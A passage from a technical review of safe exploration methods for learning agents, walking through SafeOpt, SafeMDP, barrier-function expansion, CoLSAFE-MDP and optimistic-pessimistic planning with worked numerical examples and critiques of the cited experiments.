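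The comparison favours LoSBO because the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. The comparison also covered only functions of one variable, with 20 steps per run. Nobody has proved that LoSBO will explore everything it could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to on some unusual functions, though they saw no such case.

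### What happens when B or L is wrong

The table shows what happens when B is set too high or too low. At twice the true value, the agent is safe but more than two thirds of its runs never start. At a quarter of the true value, the agent explores well but the guarantee no longer holds. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on a function of norm 5. With B = 25, SafeOpt did not find the best point in the time allowed, and with B = 1 it tried unsafe points.

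A wrong L has similar effects. In the row of four states, L = 0.7 was correct but too loose, and it stopped the agent at the second state. Now suppose the agent assumes L = 0.5 and the true values of the first three states are 1.0, 0.65 and −0.05, so the third state is unsafe. From its measurement of 0.65 with an error of 0.1, the agent calculates a guaranteed value of 0.05 for the third state. It goes there and violates the constraint. The agent could not have detected the problem from its earlier measurements, because the value changed by only 0.35 between the first two states.

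The kernel's length scale can also be too short or too long. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) shows this with one artificial function and three length scales. At 0.1, the certified set grows in small steps. At 0.5, the model certifies an unsafe region after the first measurement, and the algorithm then tries a point there. Fiedler and colleagues also saw violations when they made the length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the overall rate can't be higher than the worst function's rate.

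Fiedler and colleagues object to lowering β or B until a stalled agent starts moving, because this tuning takes place on the real system, where the safety requirement already applies. Designers are tempted to do it because an overcautious agent visibly stalls, while an overconfident one may run well until it does damage.

### Can the agent learn B or L from data?

The agent can estimate the constant L from measurements, but it can only measure where it already knows it is safe. In the row of three states, the largest change it has seen is 0.35. If it adds 40% for caution, it gets L = 0.49 and certifies the unsafe state. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues reject methods that estimate L from data when no violation is acceptable. Estimating B from data has the same problem. Wenzel and colleagues explain that any finite set of measurements gives only a lower limit on the norm, because the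 function can always vary more between the measured points.

Tokmak and colleagues get an upper estimate of the norm by adding an assumption. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It sets B near the top of this list, leaving out a limited number of the largest norms. An earlier method from the same group, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimated the norm from data, but Tokmak and colleagues say it lacked a proof that the resulting optimisation is safe.

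In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the newer algorithm underestimated the norm twice. It also learned corrections to controllers for six simulated systems, including a lunar lander in wind, without a safety violation. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when B was small, and usually explored little or stopped early when B was large. On a real pendulum, the newer algorithm tuned two controller settings over 30 trials, all of them safe.

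The guarantee depends on the assumption that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random ones come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior belief about the real function. It replaces a guess about one number with a guess about what kinds of functions occur in nature. The 200 test functions were also random combinations of kernel functions, so the assumption suited them well. Even if the assumption holds, the settings in these experiments guarantee safety over a whole run with a probability of only about 89%, because the chance that B is wrong adds to δ.

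Tokmak and colleagues also point out that the true norm can be larger than necessary. A controller's performance may change smoothly across all the safe settings and then collapse where the system becomes unstable. That collapse raises the norm of the whole function, even though the agent will never try those unstable settings. Their algorithm therefore also estimates separate norms for small regions around the points it has measured, and can use a smaller B in the smooth regions.

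Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without such random functions. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and calculate the norm of the smoothest function through each set of points. For functions that are smooth enough, theory predicts how fast these norms rise towards the true norm, so the method can extrapolate to an infinitely fine grid. The estimates came very close in the 16 test cases where the true norm was known. The researchers say that one version of the method always gives an upper limit, but in one case in their own results it fell short of the true norm by less than 0.002%.

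A deadlocked agent can't use this method because it requires exact measurements, up to 513 for a function of one variable in these tests, and safe access to every grid point. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy and restricted measurements to future work. Even an exact norm for the certified set would not limit how sharply the function changes just outside it, and the agent needs that limit to expand the set.

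B and L still come mostly from outside the agent's own data. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes a known Lipschitz constant and notes that this constant can be more intuitive to estimate from data than others.

In Kirschner and colleagues' accelerator work, operators look at plots of the predicted safe set during tuning and adjust the length scale by eye. This uses their expertise but gives no failure probability.

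Designers can also shrink the margin by borrowing data to reduce σ. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tune mobile phone antennas, where testing one setting can take a day. They warn that a cautious exploration setting combined with a poor initial safe set can keep the algorithm from ever leaving that set. Their algorithm starts with ten data points from the most similar other antenna in the network. The Gaussian process treats these points as measurements of the new antenna, so its safety bounds are less reliable the more the two antennas differ.

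## Can the agent enlarge its certified set from the inside?

Expansion schemes address the reward stall by making the agent measure at expanders without leaving its certified set. Most of them descend from SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced this algorithm for choosing among settings, such as electrode positions for stimulating an injured spinal cord. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of one setting's value. Every setting the algorithm tries must have a value of at least some threshold, taken here as 0.

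### The SafeOpt loop

SafeOpt starts from a seed, which is one or more settings that the designer knows to be safe. It then repeats four steps.

1. For every setting, compute an interval that contains the true value with high probability. This is the GP's prediction plus or minus βσ, cut down to its overlap with all earlier intervals for that setting.
2. Certify every setting for which some already certified setting satisfies: lower end of its interval − L × distance ≥ 0.
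3. Mark the expanders. A certified setting is an expander if the upper end of its interval − L × distance ≥ 0 for at least one setting that is still uncertified. Also mark every certified setting that could still turn out to be the best one.
4. Try the marked setting with the widest interval, give the result to the GP, and return to step 1.

The lower ends decide what is safe to try, and the upper ends only help decide what is worth trying.

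Suppose a robot's controller has one gain, which can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and L is 0.5 per unit of gain. SafeOpt has certified gains 1, 2 and 3. The last column shows the lower bound each certified gain would give for gain 4 if its own true value were at the top of its interval.

| Gain | Interval | Width | Best case for gain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
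| 3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Gains 2 and 3 are expanders. Gain 2 has the widest interval, so SafeOpt tries it first. Suppose the result narrows its interval to between 0.8 and 0.9. The best case for gain 4 based on gain 2 is now −0.1, so gain 2 is no longer an expander. SafeOpt tries gain 3 next, and if that interval narrows to between 0.55 and 0.65, gain 4 has a guaranteed value of 0.05 and enters the certified set. (A real GP would also narrow the intervals of neighbouring gains.) The trial of gain 2 did not help expand the set. SafeOpt chose it because its rule picks the expander with the widest interval, not the one most likely to expand the set.

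SafeOpt's certified set stops growing only when there is nothing left to certify at the chosen precision, ε. Suppose SafeOpt has tried its expanders until all their intervals are narrower than ε. Take any uncertified setting that an agent could certify if it knew f(x) at some certified x to within ε, so that f(x) − ε − L × distance ≥ 0. The upper end of the interval at x is at least f(x), so x passes the expander test and its interval is narrower than ε. The lower end is therefore above f(x) − ε, so the uncertified setting passes the test in step 2 and the set grows.

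Sui and colleagues turn this into a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, and it finds a setting within ε of the best reachable one once the number of trials t satisfies

t ≥ 8(n + 1)β²γ / (ε² ln(1 + 1/s²))

Here n is the number of settings in the largest reachable set, s is the noise level, and β and γ grow with t. For 100 reachable settings, with ε and s at 0.1, δ at 0.01 and γ held at 10, their formula for β (the older of the two compared above) gives about 23 trillion trials. The tighter formula's multiplier of 7.4 still gives almost 10 million. So the theorem shows that expansion finishes, but it does not give a useful estimate of how long that takes.

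Sui and colleagues simulated SafeOpt on 100 random functions over a 50-by-50 grid, with 100 different seeds for each function. They compared it with a rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest optimistic estimate, and 100 trials were enough to show a benefit. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it passed over low-value settings just inside the boundary, which is an example of the reward stall. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average. Its advantage was smaller on real data. With film ratings, it reached a slightly larger set of films than the simpler rule, and the results were similar on spinal stimulation data from rats.

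Later versions relax parts of the scheme. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does not need L and counts a setting as an expander if an optimistic result there would let the GP certify a new setting. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several constraints and proves that the certified set will grow within a limited number of trials unless growth is impossible.

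### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can move directly from one certified setting to any other, but a robot has to travel between the places it measures. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts SafeOpt's loop to a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes a finite number of states with known, deterministic transitions, and only the safety value of each state is unknown.

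SafeMDP certifies a new state only if its value is certain to be high enough, the agent can reach it from the current set in one action, and the agent can return through safe states in any number of steps. The agent then takes the shortest certified path to the most uncertain expander, measures there, and recomputes the set. SafeMDP also requires a certified path between any two states of its seed, whereas SafeOpt can start from two separate groups of safe settings and expand both.

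The researchers tested SafeMDP on terrain data from Mars, an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre cells. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the safety limit at 25 degrees to be cautious. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe action. A version without the return condition soon reached a state from which no safe path led to its next target. Another version kept all the safety conditions but measured the most uncertain transition anywhere in the certified set instead of the most uncertain expander. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

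Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP explores the whole safely reachable region with high probability, but their experiment does not test that theorem. They fixed β by hand, which aims for safety at each step rather than over the whole run, and they certified states from the GP's bounds without using the Lipschitz constant L. They also had to tune the kernel, because with one-metre cells, more cautious settings would have kept certification from extending from one cell to the next.

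With a barrier filter, the problem is almost the reverse of the rover's. The car in the cruise-control example can compute h but does not know how strongly its brakes act. SafeMDP uses known transitions to work out where the agent can go and whether it can return, but the car has to learn its transitions.

A barrier condition also guarantees less than a return path, because it ensures only that some input keeps the agent inside the safe set. A rover on the flat floor of a crater can stay safe there forever but can no longer measure anything outside the crater. An agent that checks only whether it can stay safe may therefore make a safe move that ends its exploration.

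### Growing a barrier

Wang and colleagues run the expansion loop with a barrier function. They describe a drone by dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x) and learn the unknown part d with a GP. Instead of certifying states one by one, they look for the function h whose safe set has the largest volume, provided that every state x in the set satisfies

maxᵤ [∇h · g(x)u] + ∇h · (f(x) + d̂(x)) − β|∇h|σ(x) + a h(x) ≥ 0

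Here ∇h is the gradient of h, d̂ is the GP's prediction of d, and a is a constant that sets how fast h may fall. The first term is the most any permitted input can do to raise h, and the term with σ is the uncertainty margin. Because d does not depend on the input, we can work out the best input and the worst model error separately.

Using a barrier function already gives the agent more room than the older Lyapunov function approach. For a system with two variables, Wang and colleagues compute the best safe region of each kind, using quadratic functions for both. Their formulas give an area of about 4.3 for the barrier region and about 2.6 for the Lyapunov region.

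Nobody can solve the volume problem exactly, since it has a condition at every one of infinitely many states and h could be any function. Wang and colleagues therefore check the condition only on a grid with spacing τ, and require a surplus at each grid point of

(L₁ + aL₂)τ

where L₁ and L₂ limit how fast dh/dt and h can change with distance. With L₁ = 2, L₂ = 1, a = 1 and τ = 0.1, the required surplus is 0.3. A grid point with a surplus of 1.5 covers all states within 0.5 of it, so the program can check sparsely where there is a lot of room and densely where there is little. The surplus is an additional margin, and measurements do not shrink it. A boundary state whose true surplus is only 0.2 stays uncertified until the designer refines the grid.

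They also fix the form of h in advance, leaving only a few parameters to adjust. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with a small safe set from a cautious barrier.
2. Find the grid state in the set where σ is largest.
3. Steer towards that state with a nominal controller, passing every input through the safety filter.
4. Measure d there, update the GP, and solve for the largest set again.
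5. Stop when a round enlarges the set by no more than a small tolerance.

Step 2 is the rule that did badly in the rover test, since it looks for uncertainty anywhere in the safe set rather than for expanders. The difference may matter less in practice, because *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors* notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set, where a measurement is most likely to extend it.

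Step 5 is a more serious weakness. A set can need several measurements before it grows. In the four-state row with L = 0.6, for example, the agent had to average four readings at the second state. An agent following step 5 would stop after the first reading. Wang and colleagues do not prove that their algorithm reaches the largest set it could.

### The simulated drone

In their test, the drone weighed 1.4 times as much as its model assumed, and an unknown constant wind pushed it with an acceleration of 0.1 g. It flew up and down inside an ellipsoid with a half-height of 0.6, and the goal was to learn how fast it could safely fly vertically. With y for the height difference from the centre and w for the vertical speed, the barrier was

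h = 1 − y²/0.36 − c w² − (terms for sideways position and speed)

Learning could adjust only the barrier parameter c. A smaller c permits more speed, up to 1/√c at the centre. Learning lowered c from 6.3 to 0.6, which raised the speed limit at the centre from about 0.40 to 1.29 metres per second, assuming lengths are in metres. The drone never left its certified set.

A rough calculation indicates how much further the expansion could have gone. A drone descending along the edge of the set has to slow down fastest near the bottom, at 0.6/(0.36c), or about 2.8 metres per second squared for c = 0.6. Wang and colleagues limit the thrust to 1.8 times the drone's weight but don't say whether they mean the modelled or the true weight. If they mean the modelled weight and the wind blows sideways, the real drone can slow its descent by at most (1.8/1.4 − 1)g, which is also about 2.8. The expansion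 would then have ended almost exactly at the drone's physical limit, with no deadlock. If they mean the true weight, c could have gone as low as 0.21, and the expansion stopped well short of the limit.

Having only one parameter made the task easier, but it also means that one value of c sets the whole boundary. Near the top of the ellipsoid, gravity alone slows a rising drone at 9.8 metres per second squared, so the drone could safely fly faster there than c = 0.6 allows. The barrier cannot permit this because the bottom of the ellipsoid limits c for both ends. The test also breaks one of the method's assumptions, because the GP for d takes only the state, while a wrong mass changes the effect of the thrust and so makes the model error depend on the input. The drone stayed safe, but the probability guarantee does not cover this case.

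The loop also needs a way to reach the state it has chosen. Wang and colleagues assume that it is always possible to design a controller that goes there from the current state. SafeMDP doesn't need this assumption, because its certified set includes only states with a proven path. The safety filter can interfere with reaching the chosen state, because when it overrides the nominal controller, it guarantees only that the drone stays in the set. If the drone can't reach the chosen state, the uncertainty there never falls, and the algorithm would pick the same state again in the next round.

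The assumption is mild for a drone on a vertical line but less so for the car. The car can only pass through a state with a speed of 24 metres per second and a gap of 60 metres, because the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. To measure at that state four times, the car would have to drop back and approach again three times.

### Faster estimates

GP computations slow down as data accumulate, because the work grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In a separate simulation, Wang and colleagues kept each GP calculation under 20 milliseconds by storing only 300 data points and discarding the least relevant one at each step. But uncertainty rises again in places whose data the program has discarded.

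CoLSAFE-MDP, the algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaces the GP with a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance λ, called the bandwidth. It stores three running sums for each state and updates only the sums for states near the new measurement, so an update takes the same time however much data it has. The algorithm first expands the certified set, using reach and return conditions like those of SafeMDP, and only then pursues reward, which rules out the reward stall by design.

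If all measurements within the bandwidth count equally, N of them give an error bound of

Lλ + (s/N) √(1 + N) √(2 ln(2|S| √(1 + N)/δ))

where |S| is the number of states and s is the noise level. The term Lλ covers the possible difference between a state and the neighbours averaged with it, and more data do not reduce it. With the researchers' settings for a 20-by-20 grid (L = 0.08, λ = 1, s = 0.04 and δ = 0.05), the bound is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.08. To certify a neighbour one unit away, the agent must subtract another 0.08, so it can never expand past a state whose value is less than 0.16 above the threshold. An agent with perfect measurements would need only 0.08. The faster estimator thus makes a boundary stall more likely, although a smaller bandwidth lowers the floor if the agent can collect more data at each state.

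On random 20-by-20 grids, the algorithm found rewards comparable to those of SNO-MDP, a GP-based algorithm from 2020, while its running time stayed almost flat between 50 and 300 iterations. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain with a slope limit of 29 degrees, the researchers report these results:

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
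| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward after learning | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

The first row cannot be a count of different cells, because the grid has only 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe. The claim of nearly three times as many safe states is therefore doubtful, and the comparison is uneven because this version of SNO-MDP deliberately stops expanding once the best policy stays inside the certified set. The difference in computing time is more credible because it follows from how the two estimators work. The researchers acknowledge that their algorithm expands more conservatively and needs more iterations. That suits a rover with a slow processor, but not a machine on which each measurement is expensive.

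### Slippery ground

SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP assume that an action always leads to the same next state. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its agent knows the probability of each outcome of an action, such as a rover skidding, and learns the safety values with a GP.

Random transitions change both the arrival and the return condition. The agent may try to reach a new state only if every possible outcome of the action is a safe state that allows a return. A state allows a return if the agent can eventually get back to the old certified set with probability 1, without any risk of leaving the safe states on the way. The return can take arbitrarily long, since the agent may repeatedly skid off course and have to replan.

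Suppose a rover moves forward 90% of the time and otherwise slips one cell to the left or right. SafeMDP's conditions, which ignore slips, let the rover cross a corridor one cell wide between steep slopes. Under Shinde and colleagues' conditions, it never enters, because each step could end on a slope. It can cross a corridor three cells wide. After a slip from the middle lane, the rover can steer back towards the middle, and a slip during that move only takes it forward or backward along the edge lane. Random motion reduces what the agent can certify, even where it knows the terrain perfectly.

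For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues assume Gaussian motion noise and calculate a safety bound over the distribution of places where the agent might end up. They no longer require a return path, because finding one would take too much computation. The agent stays safe at each moment, but it may get stuck where it cannot finish its task. They also tighten the threshold by half the longest step times L to keep the path between two checked states safe. Shorter steps reduce this margin.

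When no new states qualify, the method can lower β by 1% at a time down to a chosen minimum, automatically or after asking the user. Halving β takes 69 such reductions. Fiedler and colleagues' objection to tuning a stalled agent on the real system also applies here.

Shinde and colleagues also apply the method to a robot arm that must push containers on a table without tipping them over. They record each container's safety data relative to its position, so the data stay valid when the container moves. With several containers, the robot may go only where it is safe with respect to all of them. When a container moves, that shared region can shrink, so the certified set no longer grows steadily as it does in SafeOpt.

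### What no amount of measuring can certify

All these schemes face the limit that stopped the agent in the row of four states with L = 0.7. Suppose an agent has perfect knowledge of the safety value f at every state in some set R, and that even this knowledge certifies nothing outside R. Then for every state x outside R and every state s inside it, f(s) − L × distance(s, x) is below 0. Now define a second function:

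F(x) = the largest value of f(s) − L × distance(s, x) over all s in R

F equals f in R, is below 0 everywhere outside R, and never changes faster than L allows. The agent's data therefore fit F as well as they fit f, and under F every state outside R is unsafe. An agent that never takes a step it can't certify must behave the same way whether the true function is f or F, so it never leaves R.

The argument does not depend on how the agent chooses its measurements or processes them. Better expanders, faster estimators and longer planning only help the agent reach the edge of R sooner. This is why Sui and colleagues measure success against the best reachable setting. With known transitions, the limit is even tighter, because the agent also needs certified paths to each state and back. SafeMDP never sends the rover onto a flat plain beyond a ridge, even if the whole plain is safe, or into a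 valley that the rover could enter but not leave.

The limit depends on what the agent assumes. F obeys the Lipschitz assumption, but its RKHS norm may be too large for an agent that assumes a known bound B. Such an agent can rule out some of the unfavourable worlds and certify more. Bottero and colleagues accordingly define their reachable set from the functions that satisfy the GP's assumptions, without L. The same reasoning applies to the remaining functions, so a stronger assumption moves the limit outwards but does not remove it.

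An agent may also be unable to certify a state that is probably safe. If the next state has a 95% probability of being safe under a GP model, an agent that requires 99.9% will not go there. To get past this limit, the agent needs a better-founded assumption, data or a seed from outside, or permission to take an uncertified step. Some methods allow uncertified steps when a backup controller can intervene, so they can jump to disconnected regions. *GoSafe* (2021) is one of these methods, but its proof covers only the optimum of what it can safely reach.

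### The cost of measuring the whole boundary

Reaching the limit can also take far too many measurements. If the certified set is a box five length scales wide in every direction, and one measurement is enough for each cell one length scale wide, the set has 16 cells along its boundary with two state variables, 544 with four, and about 1.9 million with nine. Wang and colleagues first used nine inputs for their drone's GP, but found that the model generalised much better without the three position variables. Leaving those out would reduce the count to about 15,000. Prior knowledge of which variables matter can therefore save more measurements than a better rule for choosing where to measure.

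Most methods also compute their sets on a grid, whose size grows in the same way. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* argues that such methods do not extend directly to continuous domains.

Exploration also requires moves between measurements. The most uncertain expander may be on the far side of the certified set, and Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can cause long trips. For CoLSAFE-MDP, the proven limit on exploration moves is the length of the longest trip, times the number of states, times the measurements needed per state. On an open 20-by-20 grid with the settings above, the longest trip is 38 moves and an error bound of 0.10 requires 97 measurements per state, so the limit is about 1.5 million moves. The real number should be much lower, because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring states.

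Much of this work may not increase the reward, because certifying states on one side of the set is of little use when the state the agent needs is on the other. SafeOpt does not distinguish between expanders that lead towards high values and those that do not, and CoLSAFE-MDP explores before it considers reward. Shinde and colleagues instead rank the uncertified states by how close they are to the goal and measure the expanders that could help certify the closest ones, an approach they take from earlier reward-directed methods. If none of those expanders is uncertain enough to be worth measuring, the agent moves on to the next closest group, so it can still end up measuring most of the boundary.

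## How can an agent be optimistic about reward while staying pessimistic about safety?

An agent can avoid measuring the whole boundary of its safe set by using the optimistic safety estimate to look for reward. As in SafeOpt, it takes only actions that are safe under the pessimistic estimate. It uses the optimistic estimate to work out what it could do if the unknown safety values turned out well, and it measures only where that could lead to more reward.

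The agent may break something if its pessimistic estimate is too high, whereas an optimistic estimate that is too high leads it to waste some trials on something that turns out to be impossible.

### Three corridors

Suppose a robot stands at a junction where it earns a reward of 1.0 per visit. Three corridors lead away, and the robot has certified the first state of each as safe. It knows the reward everywhere. Only the safety values are uncertain, and they change by at most L = 0.5 between neighbouring states.

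| Corridor | Safety interval of the first state | Width | What lies beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.7 | A dead end with a reward of 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | A dead end with a reward of 3.0 |
| C | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 | A state with a reward of 0.2, then one that a map shows to be unsafe, then one with a reward of 5.0 |

All three first states are expanders. SafeOpt's rule picks the one with the widest interval, so a robot following it visits A, then C, then B.

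The robot can do better by first computing an optimistic certified set, which contains every state it could still certify, one after another, if the safety values turned out as high as its data allow. The end of corridor A is in this set, but its reward of 0.8 is less than the robot already earns. The reward of 5.0 in corridor C is not in the set, because the robot would have to cross a state it knows to be unsafe. Without that reward, corridor C offers only 0.2. The robot therefore explores corridor B. If a measurement there narrows the safety interval to between 0.55 and 0.65, the robot can certify the end of the corridor and collect 3.0.

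If the measurement instead gives an interval of 0.35 to 0.45, the end of the corridor has a best case of −0.05 and drops out of the optimistic set. Nothing left in the set beats 1.0, so the robot stops exploring. A robot without an optimistic set would go on to measure A and C.

### Why chasing reward is not enough

The robot knew all the rewards in advance. Usually an agent has to learn them too, but Bottero and colleagues show that seeking information about reward often does not push the agent beyond the certified set. They start from a standard rule that tries the setting whose result would reveal the most about the highest reward available. The agent can apply this rule only inside the certified set, so it learns about the best setting there.

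The rule gives each setting a score. With θ for the gap between the best value and the predicted value, divided by the standard deviation, the score is

θψ(θ) / (2Ψ(θ)) − ln Ψ(θ)

where ψ and Ψ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Suppose the best value in the set is about 1.0. A setting in the middle has a predicted reward of 0.9, and a setting at the edge has 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The middle scores 0.50 and the edge 0.0003. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and every reading matches the prediction, the agent makes sixteen trials in the middle before the edge scores higher. Every other promising setting inside the set adds to the delay, and the certified set hardly grows in the meantime.

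Bottero and colleagues add a second score, which measures how much a trial would tell the agent about whether some other setting is safe. If p is the probability that this other setting is unsafe, the agent's uncertainty about it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.69, when safe and unsafe are equally likely. Suppose a setting just outside the safe set has even odds of being unsafe, and the agent runs a trial at a nearby setting on the edge of the set. If the safety value at the edge has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 with the value at the outside setting, their formula gives an average drop in uncertainty of about 0.32. The drop is only 0.01 if the correlation is 0.2. It is 0.05 if the correlation is still 0.9 but earlier trials have cut the standard deviation at the edge to 0.05.

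The agent then tries the setting whose larger score is highest. In the example, it first tries the middle, where that score is 0.50. One matching reading lowers the score there to 0.28, so the agent tries the edge next, where the score is 0.32.

In tests on 50 random problems with two adjustable parameters, the reward-only rule did about as well as the combined one when the same function served as reward and safety constraint, because the edge of the certified set often looked promising for reward as well. When the two functions were independent, the reward-only rule did very badly. Whether it stalls therefore depends on whether the points that look promising for reward also provide information about safety.

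The combined rule finds the best reachable setting with high probability, but the proof covers only a finite number of settings and an approximate version of the reward score. The rule also works best when reward and safety have similar scales. The safety score keeps expansion from ending too early, but it ignores reward, so an agent using it would still expand in useless directions, such as by measuring in corridor A.

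### Plans that have to lead back

A drone or car with uncertain dynamics may not reach the place where it planned to take a measurement. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. They assume that the agent knows the limits it must respect, such as walls and maximum inputs, but has to learn its dynamics in a single run without resets.

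The agent fits a GP to its data and treats every function inside the GP's confidence bands as a plausible model. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and each plan includes rules for reacting to the states it reaches. A plan is in the pessimistic set if, under every plausible model, it respects the limits at each step and ends in a region already known to be safe. It is in the optimistic set if it does this with a tolerance ε to spare under at least one plausible model. The pessimistic set contains only truly safe plans, and the optimistic set contains every plan that is truly safe with that tolerance to spare.

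Suppose a robot moves on a line, and an input u changes its position by bu at each step, plus noise of at most 0.1. The robot knows only that the gain b is between 0.6 and 1.4. Its known safe region runs from −1 to 1, with a wall at 3 and a reward at 2.5. The robot starts at 0 and plans to push out with u, then push back with an input equal to minus its position.

- A push of 2.5 could carry the robot to 3.6, beyond the wall, so this plan is not in the pessimistic set. If b is 1, however, the robot reaches the reward and gets back. The plan is therefore in the optimistic set, and b is worth learning.
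- A push of 1.5 carries it no further than 2.2. The return step then leaves it at most 0.98 from the centre, so the robot may carry out this plan.
- Suppose it lands at exactly 1.5. Then b must be between 0.93 and 1.07. A push of 2.5 now carries it no further than 2.77, and it can get back, so the robot can go for the reward.

The return condition serves the same purpose as the Mars rover's return path. The robot must be able to return under every model that is still possible.

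### Measuring without arriving

In general, the agent looks for a plan in the pessimistic set that passes through a sufficiently uncertain state and input under at least one plausible model. It may not get there, but it learns something either way. If the real path stays close to the planned one, the agent takes measurements near the intended state and input. If the real path departs from the plan, the agent has measured an error in the model somewhere along the way.

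Prajapat and colleagues turn this into a pair of thresholds. If the plan aims for a place where the width of the confidence interval is at least ε_d, the agent is certain to take at least one measurement where the width is at least ε_c:

ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + η) × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(H−1)), with q = L + L_w

Here H is the number of steps in the plan, η is the limit on the noise, L limits how fast nearby paths move apart, and L_w limits how fast the width changes from place to place. With ε_c and η at 0.01, L_w = 0.5, L = 0.4 and ten steps, ε_d is 0.075. If L is 1.0, ε_d is 1.14, and the agent then stops exploring once it can't reach any width above 1.14, however precise its sensors are. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for long plans on systems that amplify small differences.

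The main theorem has three parts, which hold together with probability 1 − δ. The system respects its limits at every step. Exploration ends after a finite number of plans. By then, the agent has certified every truly safe plan that keeps the tolerance ε and is connected to the plans it started with, apart from a few extra steps for moving within the safe region. The number of plans n is at most the largest one satisfying

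n / (β²γ) ≤ 8H / (ε_c² ln(1 + H/s²))

This gives about 630,000 plans with ten steps per plan, noise s and tolerance ε_c both 0.1, and the earlier values β = 7.4 and γ = 10 held fixed. The researchers also prove a lower limit for any algorithm and report that their own result matches it up to logarithmic factors when the kernel is squared exponential. These factors can be large. For a system with four state variables, an accuracy of 0.01 and B = 1, the two formulas differ by a factor of about 9,500 before constants.

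The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent starts with a region where, under every plausible model, a known controller keeps it safe and it can steer from any point to any other. An agent that doesn't know which way its brakes act has no such region, so the theorem doesn't cover the input stall.

The theorem also leaves out safe plans that are not connected to the starting ones. For example, if a drone knows how to pass a pole on the left, gradually changing that plan into one that passes on the right would at some point produce a plan that hits the pole. Prajapat and colleagues say that an agent running only safe plans cannot be expected to discover such separate plans. It may still certify the right-hand route if its data from the left also apply there, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

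### Learning only what the task needs

For an agent with a single task, Prajapat and colleagues add an algorithm called SageDynX. In each round, it computes the highest reward that any optimistic plan could earn under any plausible model, and a lower bound on the reward of the best pessimistic plan. When the two are close enough, the remaining uncertainty could not matter much to the task, and the algorithm stops exploring. Otherwise, it looks for a certified plan that includes an informative measurement, preferably near the optimistic path. The agent always has a certified way back, but seldom needs it because the algorithm replans as soon as the measurement is taken.

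The two simulated tasks were run with ten random seeds each. In one, a drone with six state variables follows a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances, and in the other, a car with four state variables follows a track. The experiments compared SageDynX with a controller that never learns and with a two-stage method that explores for the first 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) and then pursues reward. SageDynX's total shortfall relative to a controller that knew the dynamics exactly was about a tenth of either alternative's.

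The comparison with the two-stage method is the most informative because that method also learns the dynamics but ignores the task while doing so. In practice, the program checks a finite sample of models instead of all plausible ones and uses simple linear feedback rules. Computing one sequence of inputs for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time control.

### Limits on the average episode

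Much of the theory on optimism and pessimism uses constrained Markov decision processes, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit. This requirement is weaker than a barrier condition or the limits on Prajapat's drone, which apply at every step. If a collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten is acceptable. A guarantee "with high probability" here applies to the expected cost, so it does not make accidents unlikely.

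The weaker requirement allows experiments that a barrier filter would reject. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 5 per episode, a known baseline policy costs 1, and an untried policy could cost up to 10. An agent that randomly chooses the untried policy in 44% of episodes and runs the baseline in the rest keeps its expected cost at or below 5.

DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration) applies this to systems with a finite number of states and actions. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, assume a baseline policy whose expected cost C_b is known and below the limit C. The algorithm minimises an unwanted quantity, such as interruptions to a video stream. For each state and action, it keeps an error bound e₁ on the estimated costs and an error bound e₂ on the transition probabilities. In an episode of H steps, it then plans with

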